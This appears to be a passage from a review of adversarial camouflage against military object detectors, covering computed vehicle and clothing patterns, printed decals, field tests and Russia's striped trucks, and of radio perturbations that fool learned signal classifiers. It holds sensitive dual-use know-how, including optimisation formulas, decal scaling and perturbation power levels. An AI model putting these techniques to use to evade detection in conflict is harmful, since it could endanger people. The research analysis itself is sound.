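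| Detector | Plain paint | Ordinary camouflage | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 (the target) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| FCOS | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| DETR | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

Ordinary military camouflage had no effect on most of these detectors, and YOLOv8 found the truck more easily with it. The computed pattern transferred to all of them, but less well to designs outside the YOLO family. FCOS still found the truck in 55% of images, compared with 75% when the truck was painted plainly. A little smoothing did not weaken the pattern, but when Dimitriu and colleagues raised the weight on smoothness too far, the texture turned almost plain black and lost its effect. The pattern also made YOLOv8 report nonexistent objects elsewhere in the scene. All the tests were simulated, with one truck model seen from 5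 to 35 metres.

Lou and colleagues built their digital vehicle from pictures taken from many sides, using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many small translucent blobs. In an earlier version of their method, the blobs stored colour and lighting together, so the optimisation could give the same spot different colours from different sides, which paint cannot do. The new version separates surface colour from lighting and changes only the colour.

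The pattern was computed against YOLOv3, an older detector, and cut its average precision from 0.53 to 0.02 in a driving simulator. Across six detectors, average precision fell from a mean of 0.61 to 0.07. Two large general-purpose vision models were much less affected, with DINO falling from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP from 0.94 to 0.67. Larger models may therefore be less vulnerable to current patterns, but an opponent could also compute a pattern against DINO directly, and this experiment does not show how well that would work. The team also tried a 1:24 scale model. The simulated camera was 5 to 20 metres away, so the results apply more to a drone in its final dive than to one searching from high up.

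### Splinter camouflage with movable points

Most of these patterns look nothing like military camouflage, but *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, starts from a conventional design. A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into cells, each made up of the points closest to one seed point. Each cell is given one colour from a fixed palette, and the result resembles the angular splinter patterns that armies already use. The optimisation moves the seeds without changing the colours.

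Moving a seed shifts the borders of its cell. At a sharp border a pixel's colour jumps from one value to another, which gives the optimisation no gradient to follow. The study therefore mixes the colours slightly. At pixel $q$, the colour of seed $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i(q)=\frac{e^{-d_i(q)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{-d_k(q)/\tau}}$$

where $d_i(q)$ is the distance from the pixel to the seed. When $\tau$ is small, the nearest seed gets almost all the weight and the borders look sharp. A pattern of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, but here the optimisation controls only the two coordinates of each of 256 seeds, or 512 numbers. The palette and the cells already guarantee usable colours and even patches, so the loss needs no extra terms for either.

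The first experiment pasted the patterns onto people in ordinary photographs and had only a weak effect. Average precision was 0.45 with unoptimised patterns and between 0.39 and 0.42 with optimised ones. In the second experiment, the patterns covered the clothes of computer-generated people. With the best of five palettes, a dark one called Night 1, average precision fell from 0.70 to 0.26. The other four palettes gave drops of 0.32 to 0.36. The unoptimised patterns were a fair control because they had the same colours and number of cells as the optimised ones and differed only in where the seeds lay. These figures average over ten increasingly strict requirements for how well a box must fit, so they are not directly comparable with those for the truck.

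Larger coverage explains only part of the difference. When the researchers put the patterns from the first experiment on the computer-generated clothes, average precision fell by only 0.06 to 0.08. They suggest that the first training set was too small and not varied enough.

The patterns were computed against one detector, YOLOv10b, but also worked on other members of the YOLO family. Across versions 9 to 12, the mean drop in average precision was about 0.37. The largest version of YOLOv9 lost only 0.18, while small versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 lost about 0.5. The patterns also remained effective on new backgrounds. These detectors have similar designs and were trained on the same public image collection, so the result is weak evidence of how the patterns would perform against a military detector with its own design and data.

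When the researchers kept a pattern's layout of cells but swapped in another palette, detectors did about as well as against an unoptimised pattern. Changing only one colour weakened the attack less, raising average precision by at most about 0.17, and some changes strengthened it. An army could therefore not compute one layout and print it in woodland, desert and urban colours. Fading, mud or an unfamiliar camera might also weaken the effect by shifting several colours at once, but the study did not test this. It also included no printed garments or trials with human observers, and the people in its images are large and central, unlike a soldier seen from a high-flying drone.

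### Hiding from people as well

How much a pattern's visibility to people matters depends on whether a person or a detector checks the images first. If a detector screens them first, as in the RAND scenario, an analyst never sees an aircraft that the detector missed, so a garish patch does no harm. A pilot watching live video, however, will notice it at once. On most drones in Ukraine the pilot still picks the target, so a pattern that fools only software could make a truck easier to hit.

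*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clothing pattern meant to deceive both people and detectors. The loss used to compute it has two parts. One penalises any confident "person" box according to how much it overlaps the real person. The other keeps the colours close to common military ones, such as jungle green and desert yellow, and the local contrast close to a chosen level. A separate model estimates the light in each background so that the simulated clothes match it. Training also varies the viewpoint and the size of the person in the picture. Varying the size raised the attack success rate against Faster R-CNN from 59% to 93%.

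The same pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv8 in 66% of cases, from YOLOv9 in 56% and from YOLOv3 in 40%. The paper does not report how often the detectors miss people in ordinary clothes, but its results for older patterns give a rough idea. One older pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv9 in under 0.1% of cases, so this detector can only rarely miss people in ordinary clothes. Even the weakest pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv8 in 11% of cases, so some of the 66% may be cases where YOLOv8 would have missed the person anyway.

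The evidence that the pattern works from drone height is limited. In training, the camera looked down at angles of only 2 to 18 degrees, closer to the view from a low hill than from overhead, though Yan and colleagues also filmed a person in printed clothes from a drone. The evidence about human observers is weaker still. The team reports that the second part of the loss raised colour similarity with the surroundings from 64% to 75%, but reports no test in which people looked for the wearer.

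In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), Fang, Gong and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon and the US Army Research Laboratory, used an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs. In one version the vehicle resembles its immediate surroundings, and in the other it resembles something common in such scenes, such as trees near a car park. On aerial photographs, the first version cut the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 0.98 to 0.18, and the second cut it to 0.28. The researchers also asked people which of three methods best matched the reference area, and participants chose this one in 53% of cases for the first version and 85% for the second. This shows that the method produced a better match than its rivals, but not that people would find the vehicles hard to spot. The program also edits each photograph separately, so a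 moving vehicle in the first version would need repainting at every stop. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose the second version as a solution.

None of these studies shows that a pattern can be both effective against detectors and hard for people to see. In the TNO experiments, a small patch with muted colours was much less effective against detectors than a colourful one. Coarse blocks and fixed palettes make a pattern look more like real camouflage, but none of the studies measured how long a person takes to find the target.

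### Detecting the patch itself

Software can also look for the patch itself. Van Etten (2022) tested this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* at IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. He pasted ten published patches, including some from the TNO work, into satellite images and trained a detector to find them. On new images, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, was 0.999 out of 1. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, a summary for In-Q-Tel, he argues that if patches are this easy to find, it matters little whether they confuse the aircraft detector.

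That result concerns patches that the detector had already seen in training. In a second, harder experiment, Van Etten computed 24 new patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images, varying their size and transparency, and trained a patch detector on ten of them. The vehicle detector's average F1 fell from 0.55 without patches to 0.38 with them, while the patch detector scored 0.68. From this he concluded that the patches were on average 24% easier to detect than the vehicles they were meant to hide. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better, but being easier to find outweighed this advantage. For most of the 24 patches, an army running both detectors would have lost no ability to find the vehicles.

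The patch detector did poorly on two black-and-white patches, scoring only 0.13 and 0.12, while the vehicle detector's scores fell to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten suspects that these patches looked too different from the ten coloured ones used in training. If so, a patch detector is vulnerable to unfamiliar patterns, just as the vehicle detector is. The vehicle detector also performed poorly even without patches, which makes it easier for a patch to be more detectable than a truck.

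Still, reusing a known pattern is a serious risk, because a distinctive patch on every truck would help the enemy find them all once someone had photographed a few. The TNO team was already working on a tool that would flag suspected patches for an operator to judge. Anyone could exploit such a tool by scattering printed sheets across empty fields as decoys, which the operator would then have to check one by one.

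## Painted and printed camouflage in outdoor tests and in the Ukraine war

Most of the computed patterns described above were never printed or painted. A physical pattern has to work even though printers cannot reproduce every colour, vehicles have little flat surface and cameras lose fine detail from high up. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, by researchers in Thailand and Australia, describes a decal for vehicle roofs that was computed under all three limits and compares it with a plain decal of the same size.

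### A decal that fits on a roof

The team first printed a chart of 216 colours with the printer and material they planned to use, then scanned it. The printed colours were about 46% less vivid than requested, so they restricted the optimisation to colours that this printer could produce. The decal, a square two metres wide in the simulation, also had to fit on one flat panel, because a pattern that spans the cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed can be edited into a picture but can't be stuck on a real truck.

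The third limit depends on how much ground each pixel covers. Suppose the decal is $R$ dots across and $s$ metres wide, and each pixel of the image covers $g$ metres. The number of dots that fall within the width of one pixel is then

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

With $R$ = 256, $s$ = 2 and $g$ = 0.056, $\rho$ is about 7.2. The camera blends roughly 50 dots into each pixel, so a design of 65,536 dots reaches the detector as a square about 36 pixels wide. These figures are for the simulated camera at an altitude of about 40 metres. At 60 metres, the decal is only about 24 pixels wide. A longer lens recovers some of the detail because each pixel covers less ground. The researchers blurred the decal to match the camera's resolution at every step of the optimisation, so that it could not rely on detail the camera would lose.

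The team tested the decal against eleven detection models, using 2,534 simulated views of a box truck and two pickups that had not been used in the optimisation. One model detects whatever a short text describes, and the team tried it with three descriptions, making thirteen test conditions. With one description it found no vehicles even without a decal, so only twelve conditions gave a result. The decal succeeded if a model missed a vehicle it had found without the decal. The control was an ordinary cargo marking of the same size.

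| Detector | Missed with computed decal | Missed with plain decal |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (used in the optimisation) | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% |

For three of the four detectors, the plain decal alone accounts for about two thirds or more of the misses. The first column on its own therefore makes the computed pattern look more effective than it was, because the effect came largely from having a decal on the roof at all.

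The decal worked better against segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. The segmentation model used to optimise the decal lost 12.7% of the vehicles with the computed decal and 0.1% with the plain one. Another model lost 76.8% and 17.3%, but it had found only 27% of the vehicles to begin with. Success also depended heavily on altitude and camera angle. Against the first model, with the camera pointing almost straight down, the decal worked in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres and under 4% above 50 metres. It never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees from the vertical.

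Part of the reason is that the decal had little effect beyond its own edges. The same model lost 11.1% of the vehicle pixels beneath the decal and only 1.9% of those elsewhere. To test whether the method could do better, the researchers computed a separate decal for each of 24 images, with no limit on colour. These decals erased 47% of the vehicle pixels outside their edges, whereas a single unrestricted decal for all vehicles erased 6.5%. A decal is therefore much weaker when one pattern has to work for every view, even before it is printed.

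Limiting the colours had a less predictable effect. It made the decal reliably stronger against three of the six ordinary segmentation models and weaker against two of the four detectors. The team also tried three random palettes with the same number of colours, the same lightness and nearly the same vividness as the printable one, but with different hues. The success rates for these palettes were 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. Each palette had only one trial, but the spread is about three times what repeated runs of the optimisation produce by chance. A pattern might therefore gain or lose much of its effect if it is printed on a different printer or fades in the sun.

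For the physical test, the team printed the decal and stuck it on the cargo beds of two die-cast model vehicles instead of the roofs. They photographed the models indoors and on a driveway, with and without the decal. A model at a proportionally shorter distance fills as many pixels as a full-size vehicle, so they could convert each distance to an equivalent altitude. Of 24 pairs of pictures, 21 fell within the simulated range of altitudes. RetinaNet found the vehicle in every picture in those 21 pairs, with or without the decal.

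Zero successes in 21 attempts do not prove a success rate of zero. The highest rate compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/21}\approx 0.133$$

The simulated rate for a camera looking almost straight down was 0.121, just below this limit. If that were the true rate, 21 failures in a row would still occur about one time in fifteen. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the pairs as independent, but they came from only seven camera positions. With seven independent trials, the limit would be about 0.35. The only success came at the closest distance, outside the simulated range, where the detector's confidence fell from 0.57 to 0.36. The researchers estimate that settling the question would take about a hundred pairs, and they warn against applying their limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

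### Wrapping the whole vehicle

Tests with a pattern over most of the vehicle had very different results. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered a 1:18 model car with printed film and photographed it from various angles and distances. They counted a success when a detector's confidence score for the car fell below 50%. The pattern succeeded in 65.71% of cases against the four detectors used to compute it. Success rates were slightly higher against two broader groups of detectors: 72.76% for convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and 70.63% for vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other. All three rates were about ten percentage points lower than in the simulator.

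These results are compatible with the failure of the roof decal. If a pattern acts mostly on the surface beneath it, covering the doors, bonnet and roof should hide far more than covering a single panel. The camera positions also differed. Liu and colleagues computed their pattern for distances of 5 to 40 metres and for cameras no more than 50 degrees above the horizontal, whereas the decal team photographed its models from almost directly overhead, mostly at the equivalent of more than 20 metres. The wrap was also designed with a stronger method. Its designers chose four detectors whose gradients pointed in different directions, so that the pattern could not exploit a quirk of one of them. They also penalised abrupt changes of colour. Without that penalty, simulated success against the four detectors fell from 76.8% to 63.7%, as one would expect if cameras capture coarse shapes better than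 fine ones.

The physical test compared the wrapped car with a normal one, so it cannot separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of covering a car in any conspicuous film. The decal experiment suggests that the latter effect can be substantial, so some of the 66% to 73% may have little to do with the optimisation. This would not matter to an army that only wants to hide its trucks, but if a random pattern worked nearly as well, any army could use one without doing the computation.

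### A Jeep in the desert

Unlike those two teams, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a full-size vehicle in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They drove a Jeep around a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed patches up to four feet square to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The patches were meant to produce a cluster of false detections and make the detector miss real objects nearby.

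The patches worked very well in edited images. One detector, trained on drone pictures of a Humvee, had an average precision of 0.71 both on unaltered images and on images with a pasted-in patch of random colours, but only 0.14 with a computed patch of the same size. In the drone footage, however, Hartnett and colleagues could not find a single frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

They checked for mistakes. Close-up phone pictures of the printed patches produced false detections, while a picture of a blank wall produced none. A patch edited into the desert footage also worked. The most likely cause of the failure was the size of the printed patches. In the satellite images used for some of the patches, each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents a square 48 metres across. The printed version was 1.2 metres across, one-fortieth of that width.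 Even in edited images, shrinking a patch by about a tenth cancelled its effect.

The patches were computed for one scale and used at another, so their failure is weaker evidence against the method than it first appears. The team computed only one of the eight with random changes of size, and those changes went no further than half or double. That patch also failed, but the actual difference in size was a factor of 40. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors were also trained with few resources and poorly suited to the desert. Patches computed for the drone's real altitude and lens might do better.

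The RAND report by Zhang and colleagues describes what appears to be the same test and reports a small effect. From a height of about 100 feet, two of the models drew separate boxes around parts of the Jeep instead of one box around all of it. The effect disappeared above that height. The accounts probably differ because they count different things as an effect. Splitting the box disturbs detection, but the patches were not meant to do that, and a drone steering towards either box would still reach the Jeep.

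Other outdoor results are mixed. According to the literature review in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Du and colleagues (2022) installed patches on and near real cars, accounted for the atmosphere and the observer's distance, and reported that the attack transferred to the physical world. Woo and Lee (2026) studied the same transfer for aerial vehicle detection and found a large gap between digital and physical effectiveness.

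In a 2024 TNO experiment, described in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf digitally laid a faint computed pattern over entire frames of infrared video. The video showed military and civilian vehicles driving in circles at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. The pattern was computed only from footage at 1,500 metres, but at the other distances it still cut the detector's average precision from a mean of 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength made almost no difference. The pattern also worked at every orientation as the vehicles turned. Because the experiment did not involve paint, it does not show that painted camouflage would work across these distances.

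To use the overlay, an attacker would have to break into the camera or the link behind it. The overlay also had the same number of pixels at every range, whereas a pattern painted on a vehicle looks smaller as the vehicle gets farther away. The Jeep patches failed because of scale, a problem that an attacker with access to the camera does not face.

In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues base their judgement of whether patches are practical mostly on size. They conclude that a defender would plausibly need patches at least as large as football fields, which could protect only things that seldom move. They consider it infeasible for a moving vehicle to carry a patch on its roof or in its paintwork. Their comparison assumes an aircraft watching from about 250 kilometres away, which is sensible for high-altitude surveillance but does not describe a small drone that flies along a road and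 dives on a truck. As the drone approaches, the pattern fills more pixels, and conditions become more like those in which Liu and colleagues succeeded.

They also suggest a simple precaution, running the detector on enlarged and shrunken copies of each image and combining the results. Patches are more sensitive to size than detectors are, so a patch that works at the original size should fail at some of the others. The report does not test this against a patch computed for many sizes, which would be an attacker's obvious response.

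### Tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks

Russian forces have tried much cruder patterns in the war. In about August 2023, they began placing old tyres on the wings and fuselages of their bombers and strike aircraft. A satellite image from 28 August shows a Tu-95MS bomber at Engels air base with tyres on its wings and on top of its fuselage. TWZ suggested at the time that the tyres were there to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that compare the view ahead with stored pictures of the target. Newdick treats September 2024 remarks by Schuyler Moore of US Central Command as confirmation.

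Moore's remarks support the idea but do not show that the tyres saved any aircraft. Moore was discussing AI models and their training data, and mentioned the tyres only as a familiar example. Matching a picture against a stored one also does not require a learned model. If the missiles used an older method, the tyres may have worked by preventing a match, and the case would be little evidence about machine learning.

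In late May 2026, pictures on social media showed heavy Ural and KAMAZ trucks with white paint over dark green, some in fairly straight stripes and others in leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most outside surfaces, including the wheels and tyres. Newdick compares it to the dazzle paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for warships in 1917, which made it harder for a submarine crew to judge a ship's range and course. The trucks' paint seems intended instead to stop software from recognising them as trucks.

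Ukraine had just stepped up its attacks on Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of its weapons was the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene drone that reportedly costs $6,000. RFE/RL names dark green paint and the letter Z, which marks many Russian vehicles, as obvious cues for a detector to learn. Geert De Cubber told RFE/RL that a pattern absent from the training images would certainly affect the detector's performance. Todd Humphreys thought the painted camouflage might work better than many people realise, though not for long.

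In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Major Mykola Kolesnyk, whose Ukrainian regiment flies attack drones, dismisses the paint and promises to hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". He gives no figures and has good reason to tell the Russians that their paint doesn't work. Even if his claim is true, the paint could still help, because drone crews might destroy every striped truck they find but find fewer trucks than they would without the stripes.

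None of these accounts gives figures for how often drones found or hit striped trucks compared with plain ones. Videos of burning trucks don't show the trucks that drones flew past, so they can't be used to work out these rates. Even a count of losses would be misleading if the Russians first painted the trucks that used the most dangerous roads. A useful test would be to fly the same drones over striped and plain trucks on the same roads, record the software's output before any person intervened, and repeat the flights at several heights.

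The simulations described earlier give a rough idea of how well a pattern works when it hasn't been computed to fool a detector. Random blocks of colour hid up to a fifth of the cars from weak detectors, and ordinary camouflage made little difference. Stripes are more unusual than ordinary camouflage, so they will probably have a modest effect, at least until detectors are trained on images of them.

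### Repainting and retraining

The cycle of retraining and repainting that Humphreys predicts may already have begun, and the swirls may be Russia's second pattern in it. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that both sides were continuously adapting but declined to give details.

The outcome depends mainly on speed. Zhang and colleagues draw the same lesson from the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, where the side that was quicker to notice and replace a defeated device had the advantage. They estimate that after an attack on an AI system, developing a fix takes days to weeks, installing new software takes hours, and training people in new procedures takes weeks. They can't estimate how long it takes to notice the problem, because that depends on luck and on how often someone checks the system's work. A detector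 that misses a truck doesn't raise an alarm. Zebra stripes are a poor choice for keeping an attack unnoticed, since anyone with a phone can photograph them, and pictures were circulating within days.

Painting a fleet slowly reduces the average protection each truck gets, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose workshops paint a fleet of trucks at a steady rate over 20 days, and Ukraine has a retrained detector on its drones ten days after the first painted truck appears. Trucks painted in the first ten days get an average of five days' protection. The other half of the fleet gets none, so the average over all trucks is two and a half days. Attack drones also fly only once, so Ukraine has to update only those it has not yet launched, while Russia has to bring every truck back to the workshop.

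The gains from retraining also tend to accumulate. If developers keep the old pictures in the training set, the detector can learn swirls without forgetting stripes, and Russia cannot fool it by going back to an earlier pattern. In RAND's simulated radar test, retraining restored almost all of the accuracy that the detector had lost to metal reflectors. Developers may not need thousands of photographs. Newdick notes that they can train quickly in a digital environment, where a program could paint a virtual truck in any number of patterns.

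The painters' best response would be to give every truck a different pattern, so that developers have no single pattern to photograph and train the detector on. Newdick points out that nobody knows how hard it would be to train against endless variations, and Moore has warned that programmers could spend enormous effort on such problems for little gain. Developers would have to train the detector to ignore surface pattern and rely on shape. That might work for trucks, which are large and boxy, but a detector that relies less on paint will also be worse at distinguishing a military truck from a civilian one of the same make.

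### Infrared cameras and movement

A thermal camera records the heat that an object gives off instead of the light that it reflects. White and green paint can look much the same to it, especially at longer infrared wavelengths, and Newdick expects such cameras to have less trouble with the stripes. A warm engine shows up whatever the colour of the bonnet. (Dark stripes may heat up more than white ones in strong sun, so the pattern need not vanish completely.)

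The TNO experiment lends this some support. When Van Lier and colleagues computed a pattern for visible-light video and laid it over infrared video, it cut the average precision of a separately trained infrared detector by only 7% in daytime footage and 2% at night. Patterns computed for infrared worked somewhat better on visible-light video, with cuts of 18% and 29%. These were digital overlays, but an opponent who wants to deceive both kinds of camera would probably need to control both the colour and the temperature of a vehicle.

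A second sensor helps only if the software combines the data from both sensibly. Zhang and colleagues describe the March 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times and each time discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. A majority vote among the sensors would not have prevented the crash, because two of the three failed to recognise her correctly.

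Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps tracking an object regardless of its current label. Such a system might be unable to classify a striped truck consistently, but it could still report that something the size of a truck is moving along a road at 60 kilometres an hour. Van Lier and colleagues note that their attack would not work on systems that detect movement without a learned model. Stripes do not hide movement, so they probably help parked trucks most.

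### Who sees the truck first

White stripes on a dark green truck are conspicuous to a person. Newdick concludes that the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see it, even through a drone's camera, and that it is probably meant to stop the software from finding the truck, not to disrupt the final dive. The Brave1 spokesperson says a human always authorises the strike. In July 2026 the Radionavigation Laboratory wrote that remote operators still flew the battlefield drones, but it expected AI to take over more of the work soon.

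The paint might still protect a truck if the operator depends on software to know where to look. With the Hornet, the operator reportedly selects an object that the software may have flagged, and the drone carries out the rest of the attack itself. One person could therefore supervise several drones.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software flags 80% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones. An operator watching one drone's video notices 70% of plain trucks and 90% of striped ones without the software's help. If the operator and the software miss trucks independently of each other, together they find 94% of both kinds, so the paint has no effect. If the operator has to watch so many drones that he or she notices only 10% of plain trucks and 20% of striped ones, together they find 82% of plain trucks but only 52% of striped ones. The paint therefore becomes more useful as each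 operator takes on more drones, if nobody has retrained the software.

Once the software has learned to recognize the stripes, they make the truck easier to identify. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, as Newdick observes, so a drone could search for the pattern and treat anything that carries it as hostile. This would be especially useful on roads in occupied territory that military and civilian vehicles share, where a careful operator may spare a plain green truck because it might belong to a farmer. If only the Russian army uses stripes, the paint removes that doubt, and the crew would be safer with the truck's original green.

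Russia could respond by painting the same stripes on wrecks or plywood dummies. RFE/RL reports that Russia has already painted the outlines of submarines and aircraft at its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete. Ukraine would waste drones and operators' time on the dummies, and stripes would become a less reliable sign of a real truck. Painting stripes on civilian trucks would have a similar effect, but it would endanger their drivers and conflict with the legal limits on disguise.

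## Radio signals shaped to mislead learned signal classifiers

Signals on the same channel add together at a receiver's antenna, so an opponent can transmit a weak signal computed to make a learned classifier mislabel someone else's transmission. Camouflage paint, by contrast, changes only the look of an army's own vehicles. Spoofing satellite navigation is a different problem because the false signal has to pass for a genuine one.

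### What the classifiers do

A transmitter sends data by varying the amplitude, frequency or phase of a radio wave, and the scheme it uses is called its modulation. BPSK, one of the simplest schemes, uses two phases, one for 0 and one for 1. QAM16 uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase, so each carries four bits. An eavesdropper needs to know the scheme to recover the bits. According to a 2026 survey by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, operators used to identify the scheme by looking at the waveform and spectrum. Neural networks now learn to identify it from examples, often directly from the raw signal samples.

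Radar pulses differ in similar ways. Some radars sweep through a range of frequencies and others switch phase in a code, which helps a listener identify the type of radar. A third kind of classifier recognises individual transmitters. No two oscillators or amplifiers are exactly alike, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* that flaws in these components slightly distort the waveform without affecting the message. A network can learn to use these distortions as a fingerprint.

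Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, describe a military case in which enemy units exchange sensor data by radio and an eavesdropper classifies the signal's modulation as a first step towards reading the data. If the classifier gets the modulation wrong, decoding fails. But the eavesdropper still knows that someone is transmitting and can take a bearing on the signal without knowing its modulation.

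### The received signal and the power limit

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, write the received signal as

$$r = H_t x + H_a \delta + n, \qquad \|\delta\|_2^2 \le P_{\max}$$

Here $x$ is the wanted signal, $\delta$ is the attacker's signal (the perturbation) and $n$ is noise. $H_t$ and $H_a$ describe how the two paths through the air weaken the signals and shift their phases. $P_{\max}$ is the limit on the attacker's power, which keeps the attack hard to notice and saves energy.

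Researchers usually give the strength of the perturbation relative to the wanted signal, in decibels:

$$\text{ratio in dB} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_\delta}{P_x}$$

At −20 dB, $P_\delta/P_x$ is $10^{-2}$, so the perturbation has 1% of the signal's power. At −10 dB it has 10%, and at −30 dB it has 0.1%. If the signal is 10 dB stronger than the noise, a perturbation at −10 dB is as strong as the noise. Many papers call a perturbation imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise.

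### Computed signals compared with ordinary jamming

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) presented the first attack on a learned modulation classifier. They used a public collection of 220,000 simulated signals with eleven modulations. With full knowledge of the network, they computed a separate perturbation for each signal, and the network misclassified every signal when the perturbation was as strong as the noise. A single perturbation applied to all signals at −10 dB cut the network's accuracy by half. Jamming with random noise of the same power reduced accuracy much less.

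Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, measured how much less power a computed perturbation needs than noise. With a similar network and the same public data, a perturbation at −10 dB pushed accuracy below random guessing. Noise had to be 8 dB stronger, or about six times as powerful, to do the same. In open space, where received power falls with the square of distance, an attacker with the same transmitter could therefore attack from 2.5 times as far away by using a perturbation instead of noise. Classifiers that took a longer stretch of signal as input were more accurate without an attack but the least accurate under strong attack, because a longer input also lets in more of the attacker's energy.

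Ma and colleagues found a larger gap in transmitter identification. They recorded ten small commercial radios that use LoRa, a low-power wireless standard, and trained a network that identified the correct radio 97.6% of the time. Perturbations computed with full knowledge of the network reduced its accuracy to 5.2% at −30 dB, while equally strong noise had hardly any effect.

Impersonating a chosen radio took more power. The network attributed 21.3% of packets to the chosen radio at −30 dB, 71.6% at −25 dB, and nearly all of them at −5 dB, where the perturbation had almost a third of the signal's power. It is therefore much easier for an attacker to avoid recognition than to pass as a trusted transmitter.

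### Knowing the path, the moment and the model

These attacks assume that the perturbation reaches the classifier as computed. Suppose the attacker has matched $\delta$ to the gradient of the classifier's loss, and the path to the receiver multiplies its amplitude by $a$ and shifts its phase by an angle $\varphi$. For a small perturbation, the loss then changes by

$$\Delta L = a\cos\varphi\;\Delta L_0$$

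where $\Delta L_0$ is the change the attacker planned. A shift of 60 degrees halves the effect and a shift of 90 degrees removes it. At 180 degrees the perturbation makes the classifier more likely to be right. Lengthening the path by half a wavelength is enough to cause a 180-degree shift, and at 2.4 gigahertz, a common frequency for small drones, half a wavelength is about six centimetres.

In simulations by Kim and colleagues that held the attacker to a power limit, perturbations that ignored the signal's path to the receiver failed to fool the classifier, while those computed for the correct path greatly reduced its accuracy. A perturbation computed for one receiver did not work on another. The team also computed a single perturbation for several receivers, but needed information about the path to each one. An attacker could estimate a path by listening to the receiver's transmissions,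 but a receiver that is only eavesdropping does not need to transmit.

A tailored perturbation also has to be timed precisely, because each of its values must line up with a particular value in the signal, and the attacker has to know that signal in advance. A universal perturbation avoids both problems because the attacker computes it once for use on any signal. Sadeghi and Larsson computed one in 0.3 seconds by taking 50 example signals, finding the most harmful direction for each and extracting the component these directions had most in common. It worked almost as well when they shifted it randomly in time, and even when they had computed it on a different network. They did not test phase shifts, so the problem of the path remained.

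Ma and colleagues also tried universal perturbations in conditions meant to resemble a real attack. They computed the perturbation on one group of ten radios and used it against a network of a different design, trained on ten other radios. A LoRa packet opens with eight identical signals that let receivers synchronise. The simulated attacker listened to the first two, then waited up to another millisecond before interfering. At 1.6% of the signal's power (−18 dB), the perturbation made the network misidentify 81.7% of packets, compared with 0.4% for noise of the same power. The maximum possible was about 90%, because a strong universal perturbation makes the network attribute every packet to the same radio, which is correct for one radio in ten.

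In related tests, a perturbation computed from recordings made in August and September still worked on recordings from the following January, so an attacker would not have to keep recomputing it. Knowledge of the network mattered more than recent recordings. In the attacker's worst case, a perturbation built on one type of network fooled another type only 49.4% of the time. Synchronising the perturbation with the packet also improved the results, whereas Sadeghi and Larsson found that timing hardly mattered. The two teams studied different signals and tasks, so timing may matter more for some classifiers than for others.

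### Stored data and real transmissions

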